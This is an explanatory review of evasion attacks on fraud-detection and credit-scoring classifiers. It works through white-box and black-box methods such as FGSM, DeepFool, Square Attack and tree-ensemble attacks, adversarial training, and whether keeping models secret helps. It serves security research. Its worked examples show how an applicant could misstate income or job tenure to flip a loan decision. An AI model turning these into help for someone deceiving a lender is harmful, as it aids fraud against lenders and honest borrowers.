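# Evasion attacks on fraud-detection and credit-scoring models, and whether keeping the model secret protects them

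## How fraud and credit models decide, and what their owners keep secret

Banks, card networks and lenders use statistical classifiers to decide which payments to stop and which loans to grant. A classifier takes a record with fixed fields (amount, time, merchant, stated income, existing debt) and returns a number, usually an estimated probability of fraud or default, which the institution compares with a cut-off. Some of the people being assessed want a different result, and they control part of the input. An evasion attack is a change to an input at decision time that makes a trained model produce the wrong result. Institutions usually keep these models confidential, but how much this protects the models is disputed.

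### From a record to a decision

In card payments, the model is one check among several. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an open textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, describes five layers. First, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. Second, blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements, stop the obvious cases within milliseconds. Any payment that passes these rules goes through. The system then adds aggregated features, which the institution computes from past transactions, such as average spending over a week. The third and fourth layers, hand-written scoring rules and the trained model, both use this expanded record to score the payment. One scoring rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. Finally, investigators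 look at the highest scores, call cardholders and block cards, but they can check only a few alerts a day. A card can therefore be blocked hours after a payment succeeds, so an accepted payment is weak evidence about its score.

A loan application moves more slowly. The lender joins what the applicant states to what a credit bureau reports, computes a few fields such as the monthly instalment, and scores the result. Take a scorecard with three fields:

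z = −2 + 3u + 0.5q − 0.02m

Here u is credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), q is the number of recent credit enquiries and m is the number of months in the current job. The result z is the log-odds of default, which 1/(1 + e^−z) converts to a probability. The lender declines anyone with z above 0, which is a default probability above one half. A real lender would be far stricter, but this example uses 0 to keep the arithmetic short. An applicant with u = 0.8, q = 2 and m = 20 has z = −2 + 2.4 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.0, a default probability of 0.73, so the lender declines the application.

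This is a logistic regression. Lenders like it because staff can read each weight, check that its sign makes sense, and tell a declined applicant which field lowered their score the most. Gradient-boosted trees are less legible but more accurate. The training procedure builds a small decision tree (is utilisation above 0.6? are there more than three enquiries?), fits a second small tree to the errors of the first, and keeps adding trees in this way, often for hundreds of rounds. A record's score is the sum of the values it gets from all the trees. Trees work well with mixed numbers and categories, missing entries and sudden thresholds, all of which are common in financial records. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting made up 32% of reported AI use cases across all business areas, not just credit and fraud,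 against 10% for transformers, the architecture behind chatbots. A third of the firms used AI for fraud detection.

### What an attacker does with the weights, and without them

Someone who knows the scorecard's weights can calculate which changes would get an application approved, without experimenting. The applicant is 1.0 over the line and utilisation has a weight of 3, so reducing utilisation by one third of a unit, to 0.467, would be enough. Fifty more months in the job would also be enough. This is a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights or gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each field, and in a linear scorecard it is the list of weights. Boosted trees are harder to attack even with full access, because their score is flat between thresholds and a gradient gives no direction. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine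 learning, mentions two solutions: more complex search methods, or a smooth stand-in model that has gradients.

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Some of these attacks query the model, which means submitting a record to see the answer, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) divides them by what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's scores. An applicant who lowers utilisation from 0.8 to 0.7 and sees the default probability fall from 0.73 to 0.67 can judge how much further to go, and with enough scores could solve for the weights. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only accept or decline, and has to search for the utilisation at which the decision changes. Halving the interval between 0 and 0.8 seven times finds that point to within 0.01.

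That calculation assumes that queries don't affect the applicant's score, but in lending they may. Suppose every application registers as a new credit enquiry. After one refusal, q is 3 and utilisation has to fall to 0.3. After two, it has to fall to 0.133, and after three, no utilisation is low enough, since z stays at 0.1 even with every card paid off. A lender that gives quotes without recording an enquiry removes this obstacle. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is practical against an online image service but unrealistic for one person applying for loans.

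A transfer attack can avoid querying the target model until the end. The attacker trains a substitute model (also called a "surrogate") on similar data, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and submits the result to the target. How often this works depends on how similar the two models are, which the attacker cannot measure beforehand.

Researchers normally cap how much the attacker may change a record. This cap is called the perturbation budget and is written ε when it is a distance, so the altered record x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The convention comes from images, where a small enough change to the pixels is invisible, but it fits tables badly. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, points out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but describes a quite different applicant.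 In the scorecard example, the shortest straight-line route from the applicant to the boundary lowers utilisation by 0.324, adds 0.002 months in the job and cuts credit enquiries from 2 to 1.946, which is impossible because enquiries are counted in whole numbers.

A feasible record is an altered record that still obeys the rules of the data. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort those rules into three groups: which fields can change, which values each field may take, and how fields depend on one another, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Fields that the attacker can change are called mutable features. In the scorecard, the applicant can pay down a card or lie about the job, but can't change the enquiries, because the bureau records them. Paying down the card may also make the applicant a better risk, in which case the model's new answer is correct and the change isn't evasion.

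In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) gave an early formal version of this for a loan applicant. They looked for the smallest change that flips the decision while keeping the record valid, and weighted each field by how likely an expert is to check it. In their example, the applicant flips the decision by changing the number of pets and leaving the salary alone. With full access to neural networks trained on four credit datasets, the attack succeeded almost 95% of the time, with a low of 86% on one dataset. However, the validity rule was weak. It clipped each field to its observed range but treated whole numbers as continuous, so it would have accepted a fractional number of pets.

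### Counting successes when fraud is rare

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released a dataset of 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. A program that approves every payment would therefore be 99.83% accurate but catch no fraud. Any bank would prefer a model that caught 400 of the frauds and raised 2,000 false alarms, even though its accuracy would be lower, at 99.27%.

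Two other measures look at how well the scores rank frauds above genuine payments. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends on the share of genuine payments that the model flags, which for the imaginary model is a tiny 0.7%. But only 17% of that model's alerts are frauds, and an investigator with time for a few checks a day will notice. PR-AUC summarises this second quantity, precision, against the share of frauds caught as the cut-off moves. The dataset's page on OpenML, a public data repository, recommends it for this reason. The imbalance persists: the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at about 0.002% of the value of transactions, or €4.2 billion. (That is a share of money across payment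 types, so it does not compare directly with a share of card payments.)

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked records that the model gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share the model still gets right under attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two add up to one only if the attack starts from records that the model classified correctly. Say a model is right on 80 of 100 records and an attack flips 30 of those 80. The success rate over those 80 is 37.5%, and robust accuracy over all 100 is 50%. The direction of the error also matters, since a fraudster gains nothing from getting a genuine payment blocked.

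### What an owner can hide

"Keeping the model secret" covers at least six different things, and the loss to the attacker differs for each.

| Hidden item | In the scorecard | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3, 0.5, −0.02 and the constant −2 | The exact size of the change needed |
| Model type | Logistic regression | Whether one line of arithmetic is enough, and what kind of substitute to train |
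| Feature list | Utilisation, enquiries, months in job | Which fields are worth changing |
| Threshold | z = 0 | Where to stop |
| Training data | Past loans and their outcomes | Material for a good substitute |
| Existence of a defence | For instance, a call to the employer | Any warning that a good score may still end in refusal |

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, and a weaker one estimates whatever is missing. They doubt that anyone starts with no knowledge, because attacking a malware detector requires some idea of what it examines, and an attacker who knows a model's task can infer a good deal about its training data. Credit models are even easier to learn about, because every applicant fills in the form and some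 places legally require lenders to explain refusals. The feature list is therefore usually partly public, even if the lender keeps the weights secret.

The items also differ in how quickly the owner can replace them after a leak. A lender can change a threshold in a morning. Retraining changes the weights, but a model retrained on the same loans will probably behave much like the old one, and the lender can't change the loans it has already made.

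### Two positions on secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system being used". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace how the idea became orthodox in computer security. They accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and because systems that outsiders cannot examine tend to keep their flaws. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, applies the principle by recommending that testers assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, except for some limited information that the defender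 may keep secret.

A good cipher needs to keep only its key secret. The owner can change the key at once, and ordinary use of the cipher does not reveal it. It is hard to name anything in a credit model with both properties, since every decision reveals a little about the model's weights.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the attack may have been the wrong one, as in a case Biggio and Roli describe. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear classifier. They attributed this to the classifier's complicated internal transformation, which is hard to invert. Biggio and co-workers then evaded classifiers of that type by following their gradient, and the attack also worked with a substitute model trained on other data. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same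 attack against nonlinear PDF detectors.

Biggio and Roli's survey is sceptical of security by obscurity but does not dismiss it. The options it lists are randomising when and where the training data are collected, using models that are hard to reverse-engineer, denying access to the model or its data, and adding randomness to the model's answers. The survey left open whether randomness really stops an attacker from training a good substitute. Hiding gradients had already failed, because attackers used the gradients of a substitute instead. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) defends a narrower kind of hiding, in which one classifier answers queries while a second, hidden one, trained on other features, is used to detect probing. The paper argues that this does not directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which forbids relying solely on the attacker's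 ignorance. That seems fair as long as the first classifier performs decently on its own.

The practical argument for secrecy is that hidden weights and limited queries stop most attackers. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, give the best reasons for it in card fraud. Every query needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money and may be unusable after the test. The same payment gets a different score on a different card, because the aggregated features depend on that card's history. Fraudsters can't see some fields, such as the number of recent frauds at a terminal. Investigators respond late, so a fraudster learns little from an accepted payment, and the bank may have retrained the model by the time the outcome is clear. But much of this protection comes from the way payments work and would remain if the weights leaked.

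Evidence on what real attackers do is scarce. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation. Secrecy may have kept better methods out of their reach, or they might not have computed gradients even with access to the model's weights.

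Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudster with unlimited cards could avoid the delayed feedback by using each card only once, and could work fast enough to finish before the model changes. They also warn that both underestimating and overestimating the threat do harm, since a bank that over-defends raises false alarms and misses ordinary fraud. They leave open the question, "How many cards do attackers need to pose a realistic threat?"

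## Lending Club loans: attacks with full access to the model

The simplest case to analyse is a lender that keeps nothing secret. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested this case on loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online. Their data covers 396,030 loans, about a fifth of which borrowers failed to repay. The researchers trained three models to predict which loans would go unpaid: a logistic regression, a neural network with three layers of 150 units, and a transformer adapted to tables. All three had a ROC AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered records. The researchers left out boosted trees, whose scores have no useful gradient.

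The attacker knew the model's weights but couldn't alter every field. The three gradient attacks could change four numbers: annual income, the ratio of debt payments to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, and credit utilisation. The interest rate, Lending Club's own grade and past bankruptcies stayed fixed. A fourth attack, random corruption, could also change the purpose of the loan and the zip code.

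### How the gradient attacks work

All three attacks rely on gradients. Two of them start from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. A defaulter wants the answer "fully paid", so the attacker tries to lower the loss L for that answer. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x))

The gradient of the loss, ∇L(x), has one entry per field. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, and a mask sets the entries for the fixed fields to zero. Each of the four mutable fields therefore moves up or down by ε, regardless of how much it affects the score.

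Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The clip pulls back any field that has moved more than ε from its original value. Niewzwaag and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and took 40 steps of α = 0.01. The extra steps help when the model is curved, because the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway through.

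PGD and FGSM produce the same altered record when they attack a logistic regression. The model's loss for the answer "fully paid" is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of default, and the gradient of that loss is p · w, where w is the list of weights. Since p is always positive, the gradient has the same signs as the weights for every applicant and at every step. PGD therefore moves in the same direction as FGSM until it reaches the limit of 0.1 after ten steps, and the clip cancels the other thirty. The published results for the two attacks are identical to three decimals on logistic regression and also on the ordinarily trained transformer, which suggests that the signs of the transformer's gradient rarely change over such a short distance.

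DeepFool has no ε. It aims for the smallest change that flips the decision. Let g(x) be the score minus the cut-off. DeepFool treats the model as linear near x and jumps to the nearest point where that linear version reaches zero:

r = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

On a curved model the jump may fall short, so the attack repeats from the new point, up to 100 times in this experiment. It also overshoots by 2.5% to make sure it crosses the decision boundary.

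The declined applicant from the earlier scorecard, with z = 1.0, can pay down a card and lie about how long they have held their job. If months in the job are rescaled so that 240 months equals 1, their weight becomes −4.8. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers utilisation from 0.8 to 0.7 and adds 24 months, which reduces z to 0.22, so the lender still declines. DeepFool lowers utilisation to 0.704 but adds 37 months, because time in the job now has the larger weight. This reduces z to −0.025, so the lender approves.

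### The damage

| Model | Measure | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ROC AUC | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| | Share of defaulters caught | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.737 |
| Neural network | ROC AUC | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| | Share of defaulters caught | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Transformer | ROC AUC | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
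| | Share of defaulters caught | 0.759 | 0.656 | 0.505 | 0.739 |

Each test set held about 62,600 loans. Against logistic regression, FGSM got about 1,300 more defaulters approved and DeepFool about 2,400, or 14% and 26% of the defaulters the model had been catching. DeepFool reduces the share of defaulters caught more than FGSM does, but it reduces the AUC less because it stops just past the approval cut-off, where the altered loans still rank among the riskiest approved. FGSM always changes a loan by the full step, even when a smaller change would get it approved.

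The transformer's drop to 0.505 is the largest in the table, but it may not be reliable. An appendix of averaged cross-validation results gives 0.602 for the same combination of model and attack. The neural network's figure under DeepFool also differs, at 0.751 in the table and 0.644 in the appendix. Only logistic regression's figure is nearly the same in both. However, an uncapped DeepFool attack should push every defaulter across that model's straight decision boundary, yet the model still caught 56% of them. The attack may have stopped whenever a field reached the end of its observed range, but Niewzwaag and colleagues don't explain the result.

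The FGSM budget is hard to translate into money. After scaling, every continuous field runs from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of a tenth of the field's range, and for income that range depends on the highest income in the data. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, which would let an applicant add $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling but don't give their cut-offs. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, the applicant could add $25,000, against a median income of $64,000, and a lender who asked for a payslip would catch the lie. The attacks also change income and the debt ratio separately, although the debt ratio is calculated from income.

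PGD did much less damage when it could change only the four fields, and the AUC stayed above 0.86 for all three models. In a trial without that restriction, PGD with the same ε cut the AUC to 0.74, and with ε = 0.2 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. A lender gets this protection by using data that applicants can't edit, and would keep it if the weights leaked.

Knowing the weights may help an attacker little in the FGSM attack on logistic regression, which uses only their signs. Most applicants could guess that a higher income and a lower debt ratio help, so they could carry out much of the attack without seeing the model. The effect of the card balance is harder to guess, since well-paid people tend to carry larger balances. DeepFool also needs the sizes of the weights to work out how much to change the application.

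In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) tested a PGD attack with ε = 0.05 on an unnamed credit-default dataset. The attack raised a portfolio's expected loss by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. Expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost times the amount owed, summed over loans. The attack was untargeted, so it made good borrowers look worse as well as bad ones look better, and the 5% is not an estimate of what dishonest applicants would cost.

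### Adversarial training, and a result that is too good

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked records as well as ordinary ones, with the true outcome attached to each. In its standard form it looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training records of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the true outcome. The maximum is the worst the attacker can do to the current weights. The training procedure approximates it with an attack such as PGD, updates the weights, and attacks again, so the attack keeps up with the model. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe a simpler recipe. They mixed 80% ordinary records with 20% attacked ones and trained a new model on the mixture, once for each attack and once for all of them together.

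The retrained models did better on attacked records than on unaltered ones. The transformer trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.980 under FGSM, against 0.901 on unaltered records. It caught 94% of the defaulters when FGSM had altered their records, but only 68% of the same defaulters when their records were unaltered. This needs an explanation, because an attack is meant to make records harder to classify.

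The ordinarily trained logistic regression approved 83.9% of good loans on unaltered records and the same share under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. If the attacks had pushed good loans towards "fully paid" too, the model would have approved more of them. So the attacks altered only defaulters' records, which fits the researchers' description of variants that "push charged-off cases toward the fully-paid class". If the training mixture followed the same pattern, every shifted record in it belonged to a defaulter, and a model that detected the shift could get the right answer without assessing the borrower. Niewzwaag and colleagues partly acknowledge this, attributing the rise in AUC to a shift of fixed size that the retrained model learns to recognise. But some people who will repay their loans also exaggerate their income, and a lender using this model might well turn them down.

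It also matters which model the attacker was attacking. Niewzwaag and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks against each retrained model, but for logistic regression it is possible to check. A fresh FGSM attack changes the log-odds of default from z to

z′ = z − ε · Σ|wⱼ|

with the sum taken over the four mutable fields. Since z′ can't be higher than z, the model can't catch more defaulters under attack than it catches without one. Yet the logistic regression trained on FGSM caught 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered records and 86.8% under FGSM. The attacked records almost certainly came from another model, presumably the original. In that case the test was a transfer attack by someone holding out-of-date weights.

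An attacker who can see the current weights can change their lie after the model is retrained. For example, retraining might change the scorecard's weight on months in the job from −0.02 to +0.01 because so many defaulters in the training data had claimed long tenures. Claiming a long tenure would then make an applicant look riskier, so the attacker would claim a shorter one instead. Honest applicants with long tenures would also look riskier.

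Niewzwaag and colleagues interpret the smaller gains from training on DeepFool as a sign that the boundary really hardened. The same check counts against this for logistic regression, which caught 76.8% of defaulters under DeepFool and 76.5% without it, an increase that a fresh attack could not have produced either.

A fairer test would attack the retrained model itself and alter good loans as well as bad. The training procedure in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) does the first of these. It attacks the validation records again after each update and stops once performance is stable. Baviskar generated new attacks throughout training and didn't confine them to defaulters. The AUC under PGD rose only from 0.658 to 0.666, well short of the retrained model's 0.743 on unaltered records. The data and attack budget differ from those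 in the Lending Club experiment, but a small gain is more plausible than a model performing better under attack.

### Random corruption and the invented zip codes

Random corruption, or "salt-and-pepper noise", needs no gradient. It sets some mutable numeric features to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories for others. It altered both good and bad loans, so the alteration did not reveal a loan's outcome. This makes its column of the results more trustworthy than the FGSM one.

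Training on FGSM or PGD examples gave no protection against corrupted records. The retrained models had AUCs of 0.852 to 0.861 on them, compared with 0.855 to 0.864 for the ordinary models. Training on corrupted records helped a little, raising the neural network's AUC from 0.855 to 0.873. But the transformer trained this way caught only 46.7% of defaulters under DeepFool, fewer than the ordinary transformer. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks, which gave the transformer an AUC of 0.979 under FGSM and 0.875 under corruption. The 0.979 has the same defect as the 0.980 above. The 0.875 is 0.011 higher than with ordinary training, which modestly supports the recommendation.

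They then repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another online marketplace, where the models' AUC on unaltered records was only about 0.70. The neural network trained on FGSM again had a higher AUC under attack (0.811) than on unaltered records (0.705). Random corruption had little effect, lowering the ordinary neural network's AUC only from 0.698 to 0.690.

The Lending Club file may explain that difference, because its zip codes appear to be invented. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, a course page that supplies a "special version" of the loan data, has a data dictionary that defines the zip field as only the first three digits. But the *LendingClub notebook*, a worked solution using a file of 396,030 loans, extracts five-digit codes from full street addresses, and 05113 appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia. Sayah's *Machine Learning Project in Python Step-By-Step*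 lists only ten codes for the whole file. Niewzwaag and colleagues very probably used this version, because the data they describe have the same number of rows and the same rates of missing values.

Random corruption swaps the invented zip codes in the Lending Club data, but swaps the borrower's state in the Prosper data. Heavy dependence on these codes might explain why corruption lowers the Lending Club models' performance more, but this is a guess. Niewzwaag and colleagues don't report a run without the zip codes, which would test it, so it is unclear how much the column contributes to the AUC of 0.90 on unaltered records.

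## FraudBench: the same models attacked with and without their weights

The gradient attacks on Lending Club loans all relied on a model's weights, so they can't show how much weaker an attack would be without them. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this by running two attacks on the same trained models, one that uses the weights and one that sees only the model's scores. On three of the four datasets, the attack without the weights did at least 90% as much damage to a neural network as the attack with them. On some of the datasets, access to the weights mattered far less than whether the attack kept to the rules of the data and which fields the attacker could change.

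### Four datasets, three models

Two of the datasets are familiar: the 284,807 European card payments from 2013 and the Lending Club loans, this time in a larger file of 1.34 million. IEEE-CIS holds 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and Sparkov holds 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent. Zeng and colleagues drew a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. The Lending Club test set therefore has about 26,800 loans, but the European card test set has only about ten frauds.

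The researchers trained a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees), and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. The figures below are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of bad cases, which is 0.20 for Lending Club. The network scored only 0.308 there without any attack, but weak performance seems to be normal for this data. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) got a ROC AUC of about 0.72 from three other networks. They prepared the loan data themselves because most ready-made versions contain fields that reveal the outcome. The models in the previous section had a ROC AUC of about 0.90, which is one more reason to be suspicious of the invented zip codes.

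### CAPGD: the attack with the weights

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces CAPGD, a version of the many-step gradient attack PGD that adjusts its own step size. CAPGD changes a record to raise the model's loss on the record's true outcome. The first step is 2ε long. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far hasn't improved. Each move also carries over part of the previous one, which helps the attack get past places where the gradient changes direction. On Lending Club loans, CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, while an earlier attack with a fixed schedule of shrinking steps left it unchanged.

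Zeng and colleagues gave CAPGD ten steps and set ε to 0.1. They had rescaled the numeric fields so that one unit is one standard deviation, so each number could move by a tenth of a standard deviation. They then handled the rules of the data in different ways:

- The attack ignores the rules.
- The attack ignores the rules, and the researchers filter out invalid records afterwards.
- The attack repairs the record after every step. This repair is called projection.
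- The attack repairs the record after every step and also masks the fixed fields, so it can change only mutable features.

On Lending Club loans, the projection uses the formula for a monthly instalment:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here A is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. Someone who borrows $10,000 for 36 months at 12% a year (r = 0.01) pays $332.14 a month. Suppose one attack step changes the amount to $9,500, the annual rate to 11% and the instalment to $300. This record is invalid because borrowing $9,500 at 11% over 36 months costs $311.02 a month. Projection keeps the new amount and rate and changes the instalment to $311.02. The lender sets the rate, so the mask also restores it to 12%, and the instalment becomes $315.54.

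Categorical fields need a different repair. The model stores a field such as card type as a set of columns, with a 1 for the type that applies and 0 for the rest. A gradient attack turns these values into fractions and produces, for example, a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard. Projection sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0.

### Square Attack and HopSkipJump: the attacks without the weights

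Square Attack is a score-based attack designed for images (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*). It picks a random square of pixels, pushes them up or down as far as ε allows, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink during the search, on a schedule designed for up to 10,000 queries. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours, so grouping them into squares serves no purpose, but random search works on any list of numbers.

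This attack can work quickly on the declined applicant from the scorecard, who starts at z = 1.0. With ε = 0.1, it can change utilisation by 0.1 and time in the job by 24 months. Suppose it first tries raising both, which lowers z to 0.82, so it keeps the change. It then tries lowering utilisation instead, which brings z to 0.22. After two changes, it has found the same record that FGSM calculated from the weights. In a linear model, one query per field is enough to find the signs of the weights, which are all that FGSM needs. Even with the 188 columns of the Lending Club data, that would take fewer than 200 queries.

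*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack also developed for images. It starts from a record that already gets the decision the attacker wants, and repeatedly halves the distance between that record and the original until it reaches the decision boundary. There it makes many small random changes and checks whether each one leads to acceptance or refusal. It estimates the gradient's direction by adding up the changes that led to acceptance and subtracting those that led to refusal. Then it takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

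Accept-or-decline answers carry much less information than scores. With the same applicant on the boundary, at a utilisation of 0.467, an attacker could test four small changes of equal size (on the rescaled fields), moving the two fields up or down in every combination. The lender would accept both changes that lengthen employment and decline both that shorten it, regardless of utilisation, because employment length has the larger weight. The estimated direction after four queries is therefore longer employment with no change in utilisation. The true direction combines 3 parts lower utilisation with 4.8 parts longer employment, and the attack needs many more random changes to find it. Chen and colleagues note that a service can limit the number of queries or treat a burst of similar ones as fraud.

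### How much damage remained without the weights

This table gives the PR-AUC of the undefended neural network when the attacks ignored the rules of the data.

| Dataset | Unattacked | With the weights (CAPGD) | Without the weights (Square Attack) | Damage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 92% |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.109 | 91% |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 100% |
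| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.651 | 38% |

The last column divides the fall in PR-AUC when the attacker lacks the weights by the fall when the attacker has them. For Lending Club this is 0.187 / 0.203, or 92%. The 38% for the European card payments is weak evidence that secrecy helps, because each test set had only about ten frauds. The attacked PR-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.26 across the three seeds, about three times the drop that CAPGD caused.

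On Sparkov, the attack without the weights did slightly more damage. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested only white-box attacks, partly on the grounds that they give an upper bound on a model's vulnerability. The best possible white-box attack does, since someone with the weights can also run Square Attack, but a particular gradient attack need not. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found that Square Attack sometimes beats gradient attacks on images.

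The percentages for Lending Club and Sparkov probably overstate how well an attacker does without the weights, because PR-AUC has a floor. If a model ranks every defaulter as safer than every borrower who repaid, and a fifth of the loans are bad, PR-AUC is still about 0.107. CAPGD's 0.105 on Lending Club is effectively this floor (the small difference may come from how the area was calculated), and Square Attack reached Sparkov's floor of 0.003. Once an attack has reversed the whole ranking, knowing more about the model can't make the result any worse, so a smaller ε might have shown a larger gap. IEEE-CIS is more informative because neither attack came close to its floor of about 0.018. On that dataset, the attack without the weights still did 91% as much damage as the attack with them.

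These figures have bigger limitations as a guide to what a real borrower could do. Both attacks ignored the rules, and only about 0.1% of CAPGD's altered Lending Club records were valid. Zeng and colleagues ran the protocols that obey the rules only with access to the weights. Both attacks could also edit fields such as credit-bureau records. Square Attack saw the model's score after every query, whereas an applicant usually learns only the decision, and the paper reports no limit on its queries. Some of the damage may also come from making good loans look risky, which raises the model's loss but is not something any applicant wants. The 91% is closer to what a tester with free access to the bank's scoring system would retain.

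### Boosted trees

Hiding the weights might seem to matter more for boosted trees, because gradient attacks fail on them even when the attacker has everything. Take a model with three small trees that declines anyone whose total is above 0:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is utilisation below 0.5? | −1 | +1 |
| Is utilisation below 0.75? | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Has the applicant been in the job for at least 24 months? | −0.5 | +0.5 |

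The applicant with a utilisation of 0.8 and 20 months in the job scores 2.1. Neither lowering utilisation to 0.79 nor adding another month in the job changes the score. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat CAPGD's runs on XGBoost as having no effect and don't count them as evidence of robustness.

Someone who can read the trees doesn't need a gradient. The score changes only at the thresholds, so they have a finite number of cases to compare. Going just below 0.75 brings the score to 0.9, and adding four months in the job brings it to −0.1, which gets the loan approved. Going below 0.5 would also work but requires a much larger change. Real models have thousands of thresholds, too many to check by hand.

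*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed how to solve this exactly. It assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each threshold and to each leaf (an end point of a tree, which holds a value). Constraints keep these variables consistent, so that utilisation below 0.5 implies utilisation below 0.75, and each tree has exactly one active leaf. Another constraint requires the total to cross the cut-off. A standard optimisation program then finds the smallest change that meets all the constraints. The attacker can also add constraints for the rules of the data, for example that a loan has exactly one purpose.

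The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the program worked on ordinary models. Kantchelian and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, where boosted trees and random forests were among the most accurate models and the easiest to evade. They then retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million altered images, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The retrained model resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other model tested but became easier to evade with small changes spread over many pixels.

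Zeng and colleagues didn't run an exact attack like this, so they have no white-box figure for trees to compare with the black-box ones. Square Attack, which is black-box, reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.037 on IEEE-CIS (barely above the 0.035 expected from guessing), 0.109 on Sparkov and 0.179 on Lending Club. The paper's tables don't give XGBoost's PR-AUC without an attack, but the values after filtering out invalid records (0.548, 0.678 and 0.360) are a reasonable stand-in, because the neural network's filtered values are within 0.003 of its unattacked ones.

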